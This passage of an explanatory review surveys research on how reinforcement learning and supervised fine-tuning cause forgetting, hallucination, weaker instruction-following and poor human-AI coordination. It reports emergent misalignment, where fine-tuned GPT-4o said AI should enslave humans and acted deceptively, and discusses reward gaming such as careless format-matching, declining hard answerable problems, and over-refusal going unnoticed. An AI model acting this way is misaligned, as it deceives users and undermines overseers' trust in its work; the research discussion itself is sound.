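| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Science (scientific questions) | 42.2 → 46.4 | 36.7 → 32.5 |
| MC-TACO | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling external programs) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| HaluEval | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
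| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

On eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse, though a few of the changes are too small to mean much. Qwen got worse on six of the 14 and Gemma on ten. RL clearly can cause forgetting, and knowing the training data isn't enough to predict which skills will get worse.

Gemma also learned much less mathematics than Qwen, so it gained little in return for its losses. Their different starting points probably explain part of the contrast. Before the training, Gemma already scored far higher than Qwen on CoQA, HaluEval and MC-TACO, so it had less to gain from simply learning how to answer.

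Comparing the two studies raises doubts about both. They used the same starting model and nearly the same training, yet the HaluEval score rose by five points after RL in one and fell by almost seven in the other. Before RL, the model scored 10.7 on ACPBench in one study and 54.3 in the other. The prompt format and the rules for extracting an answer may therefore affect scores as much as the training does. CoQA also dominates the Transferability Index when it is applied to Cheng and colleagues' Qwen scores. With their OMEGA benchmark standing in for OlympiadBench, the index for the non-reasoning tasks is about +125 with CoQA and −1 without it.

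The RL model failed in different ways on different tasks. One ToolUse prompt asked for five facts about axolotls. The base model made a single correct call to the fact-finding tool. The RL model made the same call but then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated its calls, so the grader marked it wrong. It could still make the right call, but the extra text spoiled its answer. A failure on HaluEval looks more like a loss of judgement. The supplied background dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, and the model had to judge the claim that *First for Women* started earlier. The base model recognised that the claim was false, but the RL model accepted it.

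SFT did more harm than RL in this study too. SFT on about 40,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B made Gemma worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen worse on ten of them. But it also raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score to 63.0, almost twice the score after RL, and led to a better GPQA-Diamond score. In the Qwen comparison, the SFT model therefore both learned more and forgot more than the RL model.

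Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved on unfamiliar mathematics at every difficulty level, but hardly at all on programming or science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. These mixed results give developers little reason to expect that RL on mathematics will make a model better at reasoning in general.

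### Forgetting as a change of strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by dividing problem-solving into two steps. A model first chooses a strategy, such as simplifying an expression or searching through all the cases, and then carries it out. In their account, RL mostly changes how often the model chooses each strategy. The model uses strategies that earned rewards in training more often, including on other tasks, where they may or may not work.

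Suppose a base model chooses among three strategies, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and always carries out its chosen strategy correctly. A and C work on the training problems, but B fails. RL removes B and divides its probability between A and C in proportion to their original probabilities, so A rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and C to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The model's performance on another task then depends on which strategies work there.

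| Strategies that work on the other task | Success before | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B or C | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| B only | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The training and the model's success on the training problems are the same in every row. A different base model would have different starting probabilities, so the same training could help it on a task where it harmed this model. That fits the contrast between Qwen and Gemma.

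In general, a training problem's effect on the choice of strategy for another task depends on the overlap between their features, divided by the squared length of the training problem's feature vector. In the algebra and Portuguese example, this ratio is 0.7/1.25 = 0.56, which is also the Portuguese change divided by the algebra change (0.28/0.5). At the end point of idealised training, the only strategies left are those with the most support across the training problems, weighted by this ratio. If none of them works on the new task, the model's success there falls to zero, though real training stops well before this end point.

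In this account, SFT differs from RL because the teacher's solutions determine which strategy the model learns. If every solution in the training set uses C, the model learns to use only C and drops A, even though A also solves the training problems and was the model's default before training. The model's score on a task that needs A then falls from 0.50 to zero, whereas RL would have raised it to 0.71. A teacher that solves problems more like the student does less harm, which may be why solutions written by a Qwen model did wider damage to Gemma than to Qwen.

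To look for such changes in real models, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before RL and another 16 after it. Another language model sorted the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used a binary search in eight answers, nested loops in six and a third method in two. After RL, all 16 answers used the binary search. However, 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model might well have used those strategies in a larger sample.

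The best example of a lost strategy comes from a version of Qwen trained on mathematics and 5,000 programming problems. One test problem needs an efficient program because the input can contain 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the numbers first. After reinforcement learning, every program the model wrote in 1,024 attempts ran out of time. On another problem, however, successes rose from 0 to 74.

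RL narrows the choice of strategies, and a model can lose a good one. There is less evidence that this causes forgetting in unrelated areas. The 240 questions came from mathematics, programming and science benchmarks on which Qwen's average score had gone up, so they can't show what went wrong with tool use or false answers. It also isn't clear that a model that invents the rest of a conversation has lost a reasoning strategy.

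### Why a model's own answers change it less

Even if RL also causes forgetting, it usually causes less than SFT, and that difference needs an explanation. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and a robot-control model. They trained the language model separately on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and the robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, since a single badly chosen setting could make either method look bad. At the same level of performance on the new task, the RL models kept almost all of their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a good deal. In mathematics, even small SFT gains came with a sharp drop in other abilities.

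One explanation is that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs from those of the base model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning moves them less because it trains on answers the model itself generates, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the dataset's answers, even ones it was unlikely to write.

The three-strategy example shows why this keeps the KL divergence small. Many distributions would solve every training problem, since any mixture of A and C will do. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the successful answers, in their old proportions, gives the closest distribution to the original among all those that always succeed. In symbols, with p as the original distribution, it is

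$$q^* = \arg\min_q D(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{such that } q \text{ always succeeds.}$$

The mixture of 0.71 A and 0.29 C diverges from the base model by ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. An even split between A and C diverges by 0.46, using only A by 0.69, and using only C, as the imitating model does, by 1.61.

The researchers tested the idea on a network small enough to train many times. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. The network could therefore keep answering 4 for a picture of a 4, but if it was trained to imitate labels, it might have to learn to answer 0, which is equally correct but a bigger change. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

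When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the SFT and RL networks fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation. This version of KL divergence weights answers by the base model's probabilities. Weighting them by the trained model's probabilities did nearly as well, at 93%. Measures of how much the weights themselves had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%, so the size of a weight change is apparently a poor guide to which abilities it disturbs. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for less of the variation, at 71%.

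In the most convincing test, Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the small network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers. It forgot even less than the network trained with reinforcement learning (RL). SFT on answers written by an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. The damage therefore depends on what the model has to imitate, not on imitation itself.

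Another possible explanation is that RL also trains on wrong answers, which ordinary SFT never uses. To separate the two factors, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. The model forgot less when trained on its own answers than on answers from elsewhere, whether or not the method also penalised wrong answers. With its own answers, it forgot little.

Other studies broadly agree. Huan and colleagues measured how far their models had moved from the base model on ordinary instructions, and found a KL divergence of 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on solutions without extended reasoning. The RL model stayed close even though they had switched off the usual KL penalty. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that in models tuned on school mathematics, measures of safety and helpfulness fell as the KL divergence grew, though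 less in larger models. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which compares the internal circuits of a small Qwen model before and after training on science questions, argues that KL divergence alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. RL preserved more of the circuits there, but the model also learned the new task more slowly.

Staying close to the base model on the training task doesn't protect every skill. In the three-strategy example, RL finds the solution closest to the base model and still drops strategy B. Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is therefore compatible with the losses Cheng and colleagues found.

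### Perhaps the steps were too large

Comparisons between SFT and RL usually change several things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tried to isolate the effect of who writes the training text. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token. Either model can write the text on which the two are compared, so the researchers could change the writer and keep everything else the same.

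The learning rate affected how much the student models forgot far more than the source of the training text did. At the lower of two rates, their average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of who had written the text. With one of the two training objectives, the students reached 71% to 73% accuracy on the new tasks at both rates, so the higher rate caused more forgetting without making them better at those tasks.

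This matters for the mathematics experiments because both Huan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues used that same higher rate for SFT and a rate 50 times lower for RL. Learning rates aren't directly comparable across methods or model sizes, so the factor of 50 may exaggerate the difference. Still, some of the forgetting they attribute to imitation may come from large training updates.

*RL's Razor* is harder to explain away like this, because its conclusions rest on dozens of settings for each method. The distillation experiment was also a fairly gentle test of off-policy learning, since each teacher came from the same model family as its student and its text may have been close to what the student would have written. A model learning from an unfamiliar teacher, as Gemma did, might need to change more, even if each training step is small.

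Researchers disagree about how much a lower learning rate, which makes a model change in smaller steps, can prevent forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points out that some studies of forgetting use a single training recipe or choose the learning rate only by performance on the new task. It cites work by Lin and colleagues in which lower rates preserved general abilities with little loss of performance on the new task. If two rates work equally well on the new task, developers who look only at that task have no reason to choose the lower one. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that simply lowering the rate reduces forgetting, but the model then learns the new task less well. It proposes taking small steps while the model's errors are large, which is mostly early in training, and larger steps as the errors shrink. Both results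 could be right if some tasks require a much bigger change to the model than others.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with common settings can seriously damage a model's other skills. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found an average drop of 33.2 points in general abilities. The choice between SFT and reinforcement learning (RL) probably matters less than how much training changes the model, but RL makes it easier to keep that change small, even when developers don't aim to.

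### Low-rank tuning and replay

A developer can also limit what an update is able to change. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to some of the network's weight matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The correction depends on only 16 independent combinations of the matrix's inputs, so an algebra update has fewer ways to disturb the model's Portuguese.

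There is also less room to learn algebra. Biderman and colleagues (2024) described this tradeoff in their title, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Training needs much less memory, and the developer can remove the correction to recover the original model exactly. But a low rank restricts the directions of a change, not its size, so large changes in a few directions can still alter the outputs substantially. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that forgetting depends on how much the outputs change.

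With replay, the developer instead changes the data, mixing some examples of older tasks into the new training so that errors on Portuguese correct the weights as they did in pretraining. This takes extra computation and requires suitable old examples, which a company tuning somebody else's model may not have. Replay protects only the skills that those examples exercise.

*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes ordinary replay as a strong method and proposes a variation. The model's latest version answers a small number of old prompts, a scoring rule discards the poor answers, and the rest are added to the next round of training. This variation needs old prompts but not old answers, and it keeps the training targets close to what the model would already write. The filter is essential because replaying the model's low-scoring answers worked worse than ordinary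 replay.

A developer who controls pretraining can include some text from the later specialty at that stage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tested models whose pretraining data contained a small share of this text, such as 2%. These models started specialised training with fewer errors in that field, needed less adjustment and forgot less general knowledge than models pretrained without it. Developers can extend this approach by training on several domains together throughout.

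### Emergent misalignment

All of these methods are easier to apply when the developer knows which abilities to protect, but narrow training can change behaviour that nobody thought to test. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on several thousand examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and didn't mention the security holes. When asked about subjects other than programming, the tuned GPT-4o sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or acted deceptively. Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the model learning to give it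 to people who hadn't asked for it. Unlike the losses in the mathematics experiments, this change was in how the model treated people, so a benchmark of its other skills could easily have missed it.

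## How training for correct answers affects communication

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can still change how readable or polite its solutions are, or whether they stay within the user's word limit, because these qualities may affect how often it answers correctly.

The idealised training in the three-strategy example shows how. It keeps the successful answers in their old proportions, so the share of answers that obey a word limit after training is the share that obeyed it among the correct ones:

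$$P(\text{obeys} \mid \text{correct}) = P(\text{obeys}) \times \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{obeys})}{P(\text{correct})}$$

Training a model on its correct solutions can make it obey a length limit more often, less often or as often as before, without the developer choosing which. Suppose the model writes 100 solutions, of which 50 are within the limit and 50 are correct. If 25 of the short solutions are correct, half of the correct solutions are short, and the model still obeys the limit half the time after training. If short solutions leave too little room for working and only 20 of them are correct, the rate falls to 20 out of 50, or 40%. If rambling causes mistakes and 30 of the short solutions are correct, it rises to 60%.

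Rewarding only correct answers actively discourages a model from admitting uncertainty. "I don't know" never matches the answer key, so it earns nothing, while a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average. The formula therefore gives "I don't know" replies a share of zero at the end of training. When the model gets only one reply, the reward also discourages it from asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, because a question doesn't match the answer key either.

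### Questions that have no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in four small open-weight models. They trained the models with RL on about 40,000 competition problems and instructed them in every prompt to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as mathematics problems with a condition missing.

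The training made all four models less likely to decline to answer on all three test sets. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before the training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 0% or 1%. None of the four had been good at declining such problems even before the training.

In one altered maths problem, someone has written consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erased one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. The problem doesn't give enough information to do this, because the answer is 7 if the list starts at 1 and 37 if it runs from 27 to 44. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

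The test may exaggerate the problem slightly, because it accepted only the exact phrase "I don't know". A model that pointed out the missing starting number would have failed, although its reply would have been more useful.

### Reasoning models and simple instructions

Training for correct answers could make a model better or worse at following instructions about format and length, and the evidence on this is weaker. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three extra instructions that a short program can check. For example, the user may ask for an answer without commas, or one that ends with the phrase "Any other questions?".

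The researchers tested 23 open-weight reasoning models, all released by May 2025. The best, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems. Larger models did not always score higher. A DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights scored 41.4%, below the 44.1% of a Qwen model with four billion.

To find out whether training for reasoning was the cause, Fu and colleagues trained four pretrained Qwen models on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of MathIF problems on which each model followed every instruction, and its average mathematics score.

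| Starting model | Instructions, before | Instructions, after SFT | Instructions, after RL | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after SFT | Mathematics, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 23.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 29.1 | 32.6 |

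Every model followed instructions less often after either kind of training, but most of the declines were tiny. After RL, Qwen2.5-1.5B followed instructions on two fewer problems out of 420. Only Qwen2.5-7B declined much, from 67 problems to 44. The other three failed at least nine times out of ten before training, so their scores couldn't fall far. Huan and colleagues' larger Qwen model followed instructions about as well after RL on mathematics as before. RL on mathematics may somewhat harm instruction following, but these results don't establish that it usually does.

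Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning is part of the cause, because it puts thousands of tokens between the user's instruction and the final answer. They found that models followed instructions less often when their reasoning was longer. This is weak evidence, because models also followed instructions less often on harder problems, which lead to longer reasoning.

Two other tests avoid this difficulty. In the first, the researchers kept a small model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer instructions it followed on the same problems. In the second, they continued the model's RL training with different limits on the length of its answers. Before this training, it followed every instruction on 72 of the 420 problems. After training with a limit of 1,000 tokens, it did so on 80 and averaged 28.7% in mathematics. With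 a limit of 8,000 tokens, it did so on 60 and averaged 39.8%. The tight limit may therefore have improved its instruction-following.

Repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning also improved instruction-following but reduced accuracy. Qwen3-32B followed every instruction on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, while the share it solved correctly fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The paper describes the drop in accuracy as modest, but another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, fell from solving 51.9% of the problems to 30.0%.

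### What happens when the same model reasons first

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looks at reasoning separately from the training that teaches it. The paper reports testing 15 models on following instructions, with and without a prompt to reason step by step first. One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 requests with simple rules, such as a minimum number of words. The other, ComplexBench, has 1,150 requests whose rules depend on one another.

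Reasoning lowered the scores of 13 of the 14 models on IFEval, by the paper's count, and of all the models on ComplexBench. The size of the effect varied widely. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%.

The researchers read the cases in which reasoning had changed the result. Reasoning helped with rules that require planning, such as producing valid JSON (a strict data format) or using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and failed to follow a simple rule, or added something that seemed helpful but broke one. For instance, a model might add an English explanation to an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

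Li, Yu and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. When a transformer computes the next token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention. The researchers measured the average weight on the words that state the user's rules while a model wrote its answer. In most cases this weight was lower after reasoning, and on average it dropped further where reasoning had made the answer worse.

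Some of this drop in attention occurs simply because the text gets longer. The attention weights on all earlier tokens add up to 1, so if 800 tokens of reasoning follow a 200-token prompt, the average weight per token falls from 1/200 to 1/1,000. The larger drop in the failed cases is better evidence that the models were losing track of the rules, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether raising the attention on those words improved the answers.

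Unlike Fu and colleagues, they found no meaningful link between reasoning length and how well models followed instructions. The two studies may cover different ranges of length, since reasoning about a competition problem is probably much longer than reasoning about how to write a short text without commas. Forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point may also do harm that ordinary long reasoning doesn't.

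The paper tried four remedies, all of which leave the model's weights alone:

- Adding worked examples to the prompt had mixed results. It helped some models, but Llama-3.1-70B fell by another 33 points on IFEval.
- Asking the model to check and revise its answer helped 11 of 14 models on IFEval but made 10 of 14 worse on ComplexBench.
- Letting the model decide whether to reason helped all the models on ComplexBench, though models often chose to reason when they didn't need to.
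- Training a separate classifier to make that decision gave the most consistent improvement, but each model needs its own classifier.

The improvements are relative to a model that always reasons first. The classifier looks less useful when compared with the same model without reasoning, because it lowered the score for 10 of the 13 models listed in the IFEval results. Asking the model to revise its answer did better, raising the score above the no-reasoning original for seven of the 13, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, but this method requires a second pass for every request.

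### Emotional support and a withdrawn conclusion

Nobody can write a program that checks whether a reply comforted someone. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used language models as judges instead. They had 49 models hold short conversations with a simulated user about subjects such as grief and loneliness, and the judges scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities. One was advice restraint, which means not rushing to give advice to someone who wants to be heard.

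When the researchers tested 11 models with reasoning turned on and off, reasoning did not significantly lower any model's score on this skill, and it raised the scores of three. The average effect was +0.17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57. The researchers therefore withdrew their earlier conclusion that reasoning harmed the skill, which they had based on comparisons between different models. In those comparisons, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 2.21 points lower than GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 lower than DeepSeek-V3.2, and a small GLM reasoning model scored 2.74 lower than its chat counterpart.

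The first comparison failed because two models usually differ in much more than reasoning. GPT-5.4 is newer than o3, and its developer may have changed the pretraining data, the examples of good answers and the training on human preferences. Any of these changes could explain a two-point difference. Adding more pairs doesn't help if the reasoning models also tend to be older or to have had less training in conversation.

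Turning reasoning on and off solves this problem, but it measures only the effect of reasoning itself. The model uses the same RL-trained weights in both conditions. If RL had made it worse at listening, it could be equally bad with and without reasoning, and the test would show no effect. Detecting such damage, like detecting forgetting, requires a comparison with the model before RL. Shi and colleagues made that kind of comparison, as did Fu and colleagues with their four Qwen models.

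In the main MathIF results, which cover 23 models, those that solved more problems without added instructions also tended to follow instructions better. The correlation is about +0.77, calculated from the published scores. This seems to contradict the paper's claim that reasoning and following instructions conflict. The correlation does show that a model can be relatively good at both, but it doesn't show that mathematics training helps with instructions, because the developers of the strongest models probably worked on both skills.

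The emotional-support study also found that a skill can get worse from one model to the next without much change in the overall score. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points, while the average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32. When the researchers told GPT-5 to listen and not to advise unless asked, its restraint score rose by 3.46 points according to the main judge, and by 1.67 and 1.50 according to two others. GPT-5 could evidently still withhold advice, but didn't by default. Huang, Liu and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness went too far, though they did not test this. If they are right, the fault would lie in a reward based on people's preferences, not in a check for correct answers.

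### Does progress follow what developers can check?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, offers a general explanation for uneven progress in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*. He argues that earlier software automated tasks that people could specify step by step, whereas neural networks automate tasks whose results people can verify. A task suits this kind of training if the system can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. Mathematics and programming meet all three conditions. Other skills have to improve through generalisation from the trained ones, or through weaker methods such as imitation.

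Karpathy predicts rapid progress on checkable tasks and slower progress on creative and strategic work. He used the same idea in 2026 to explain why models could restructure a large program yet answer simple everyday questions badly, according to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. According to the same article, OpenAI was rumoured to be working on a universal verifier that would extend training on checkable answers to every field, but nothing concrete had appeared.

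The results on MathIF don't fit this argument well. A program can check every instruction in the benchmark, and a model can practise following such instructions as often as the developer likes, but in 2025 the best of 23 models still failed half the time. This was probably because developers had included little of this practice in training. Karpathy has since allowed for that, saying in a 2026 talk that users depend on whatever the laboratories "happen to put into the mix" (quoted by Dubach in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). His example was the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributed to the training data.

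This amendment makes the argument more accurate but harder to test, because its supporters can credit verifiability when a checkable skill improves and blame the laboratories' neglect when it doesn't. The argument is more useful for identifying what developers could improve quickly if they chose to than for judging what a particular model can already do.

Emotional support can't be checked automatically, but models have improved at it anyway. Among Qwen models with roughly 30 billion weights, the judges' scores rose by 3.07 points across successive generations. A model's generation explained its score better than its size did. This is compatible with Karpathy's essay, since imitation and generalisation could both contribute to the improvement, but it shows that progress on skills that can't be checked automatically isn't always slow.

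The language models used as judges are the weak point in this evidence. On real conversations between people, their scores correlated at only about 0.40 with the participants' own ratings, and a measure that handles tied ratings better gave 0.15. Some of the apparent progress may only be in writing text that language models rate highly.

### Dialogue that develops without a reward for it

Rewarding only correct answers can also encourage what looks like good communication. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that models wrote for 8,262 problems. They used a language model to label each text for conversational behaviour, such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective or reconciling opposing views.

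A larger share of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts contained questions followed by answers to them, compared with those of DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base that had not been trained to reason in this way. The gap was 34.5 percentage points after adjusting for text length. For QwQ-32B and its non-reasoning counterpart, it was 45.9 points. In one sentence-rewriting task, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included a suggestion to add the word "deep-seated", followed by an objection that the original didn't contain that idea.

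These comparisons are between different models, so they have the same weakness that the emotional-support study exposed. The paper's reinforcement learning experiments are more convincing. When the researchers rewarded small models only for correct answers in the right format, the models began to question themselves and change perspective more often. Models first trained on dialogue-like reasoning also improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in training. In another test, strengthening a feature associated with expressions of surprise made a model's reasoning more accurate.

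If solutions in which a model objects to its own reasoning are correct more often, training for correct answers will make such objections more common, even though nobody rewards them directly. This may not improve how the model communicates with users, because questioning its own assumptions doesn't require it to wait for a reply, explain anything to a beginner or notice that the user is upset. The model may debate two readings of an ambiguous request at length, choose one and never mention the other to the user.

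### Rewarding instructions, honesty and tact directly

When a program can check whether the model followed an instruction, the obvious remedy is to add that check to the reward, but the result depends on how the developer combines it with the reward for correctness. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, obeying the format earns 0.5, and the model can solve a hard problem only 10% of the time. A careless answer in the right format earns 0.5, while a serious attempt in the wrong format earns 0.1 on average, so the model may learn to give careless answers in the right format.

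If the developer rewards only answers that are both correct and in the right format, the model may receive too few rewards to learn from. Suppose it solves the problem 10% of the time and follows the format 20% of the time, and the two are independent. Only 2% of its attempts will then receive a reward. A batch of eight attempts has an 85% chance of containing no rewarded attempt, in which case the model learns nothing from the batch.

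A program also checks only the literal wording of an instruction. A model asked for three bullet points can put a page of text in each and still pass, and one asked to include a keyword can add it after the last sentence. Fu and colleagues tried a simple format reward, worth 0.1, for including the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. After RL with this reward, Qwen2.5-7B followed every MathIF instruction on 14.5% of problems, compared with 10.5% without it, but its mathematics score was 24.8% rather than 28.4%. The two Qwen2.5-Math models gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. Since this reward didn't check any of the user's instructions, a better-designed one might help more.

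To teach models to admit uncertainty, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable word problems that each model declined to answer, and its accuracy on AMC 2023, a set of 40 answerable contest problems.

| Model | Declined, ordinary RL | Declined, with 10% unanswerable | AMC 2023, ordinary RL | AMC 2023, with 10% unanswerable |
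|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 55 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 57 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 57 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 15 | 12 |

Three of the four models learned to decline to answer, and the fourth did so once 30% of the problems were unanswerable. The paper calls the loss of accuracy minimal, which is fair for some of the easier tests, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on the contest problems.

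A model can exploit this reward by declining problems that are hard but answerable. Suppose the model assigns probability u to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability p if it is answerable. Answering "I don't know" then gives an average reward of u, and attempting the problem gives (1 − u)p. When u is 0.1, declining gives a higher average reward if p is below about 0.11. Faulty training problems can make this worse. In a manual check, about 13% of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable, so the reward would sometimes penalise a correct answer.

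Excessive caution could easily go unnoticed in these tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, but the researchers did not give the models factual questions that have answers. A model that refused every factual question would therefore have scored 100%.

Another option is to give partial credit for "I don't know" on every problem. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, the model scores highest on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above 30%. The developer has to choose the threshold, and the model has to estimate its chances well.

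Training a model to be tactful and clear requires a judge. With a rubric-based reward, the developer writes a list of criteria, a language model scores each answer against them, and the total becomes the reward. For emotional support, the criteria might include naming what the user feels and not giving unrequested advice. The model being trained then learns to write whatever scores well. If "That sounds really hard" reliably gets the point for naming a feeling, the model may start every reply with it.

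Huang, Liu and colleagues built their rubric to evaluate models, not to train them, but their results suggest how rewards based on such rubrics could go wrong. When the same judge scored a reply twice, the scores hardly differed, but different judges disagreed about 15 times as much. Asking one judge repeatedly therefore makes a reward look more reliable than it is. Rewriting the rubric around things a judge can count reduced disagreement among strong judges by 85%. But countable criteria are also the easiest to satisfy mechanically, as with the three bullet points.

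Adding up the criteria also lets a model make up for poor listening with a better memory for what the user said earlier. Multiplying the scores would prevent this. If two criteria score 0.9 and a third scores 0.2, the average is still 0.67, but the product is 0.16. But with multiplication, a judge who misreads one criterion can remove most of the reward for a good reply.

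## Why the strongest solo performer can be a poor partner

Most tests measure what an AI system achieves alone. In joint work, the result also depends on what a partner does next, and a system can make an excellent move that its partner can't follow up. Solo scores don't reveal this weakness. Training a system with copies of itself doesn't reveal it either, because a copy always knows how to follow up.

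### Self-play in a shared kitchen

Self-play, the method behind KataGo, works well in competitive games partly because an opponent's ordinary mistakes do the agent no harm. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans cautiously for a perfect opponent, choosing a move that earns it 3 points against the best reply and 7 if the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score, so planning for a perfect partner is risky. The agent chooses a move that would earn 8 points with the best reply, but its partner replies badly and they get 1.

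Copies can also settle on conventions, which are arbitrary habits that work only if both players share them. To see how much this matters, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in groups of three that played with one another. They also recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and used RL to train a "human-aware" agent with this model as its partner.

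The researchers first tested the agents with a stand-in for a person, a second imitation model based on different recordings. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The stand-in was a weaker cook, which would lower any team's score, so the researchers trained another agent directly with it. That agent scored far higher with the stand-in than the self-play agents did, so the stand-in's weakness explains only part of their poor results.

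The rest seems to come from rigid conventions. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually went round in one fixed direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. As in shortcut learning, the training reward was no lower for a rigid habit than for a flexible one, because the agent's partner in training was a copy with the same habit.

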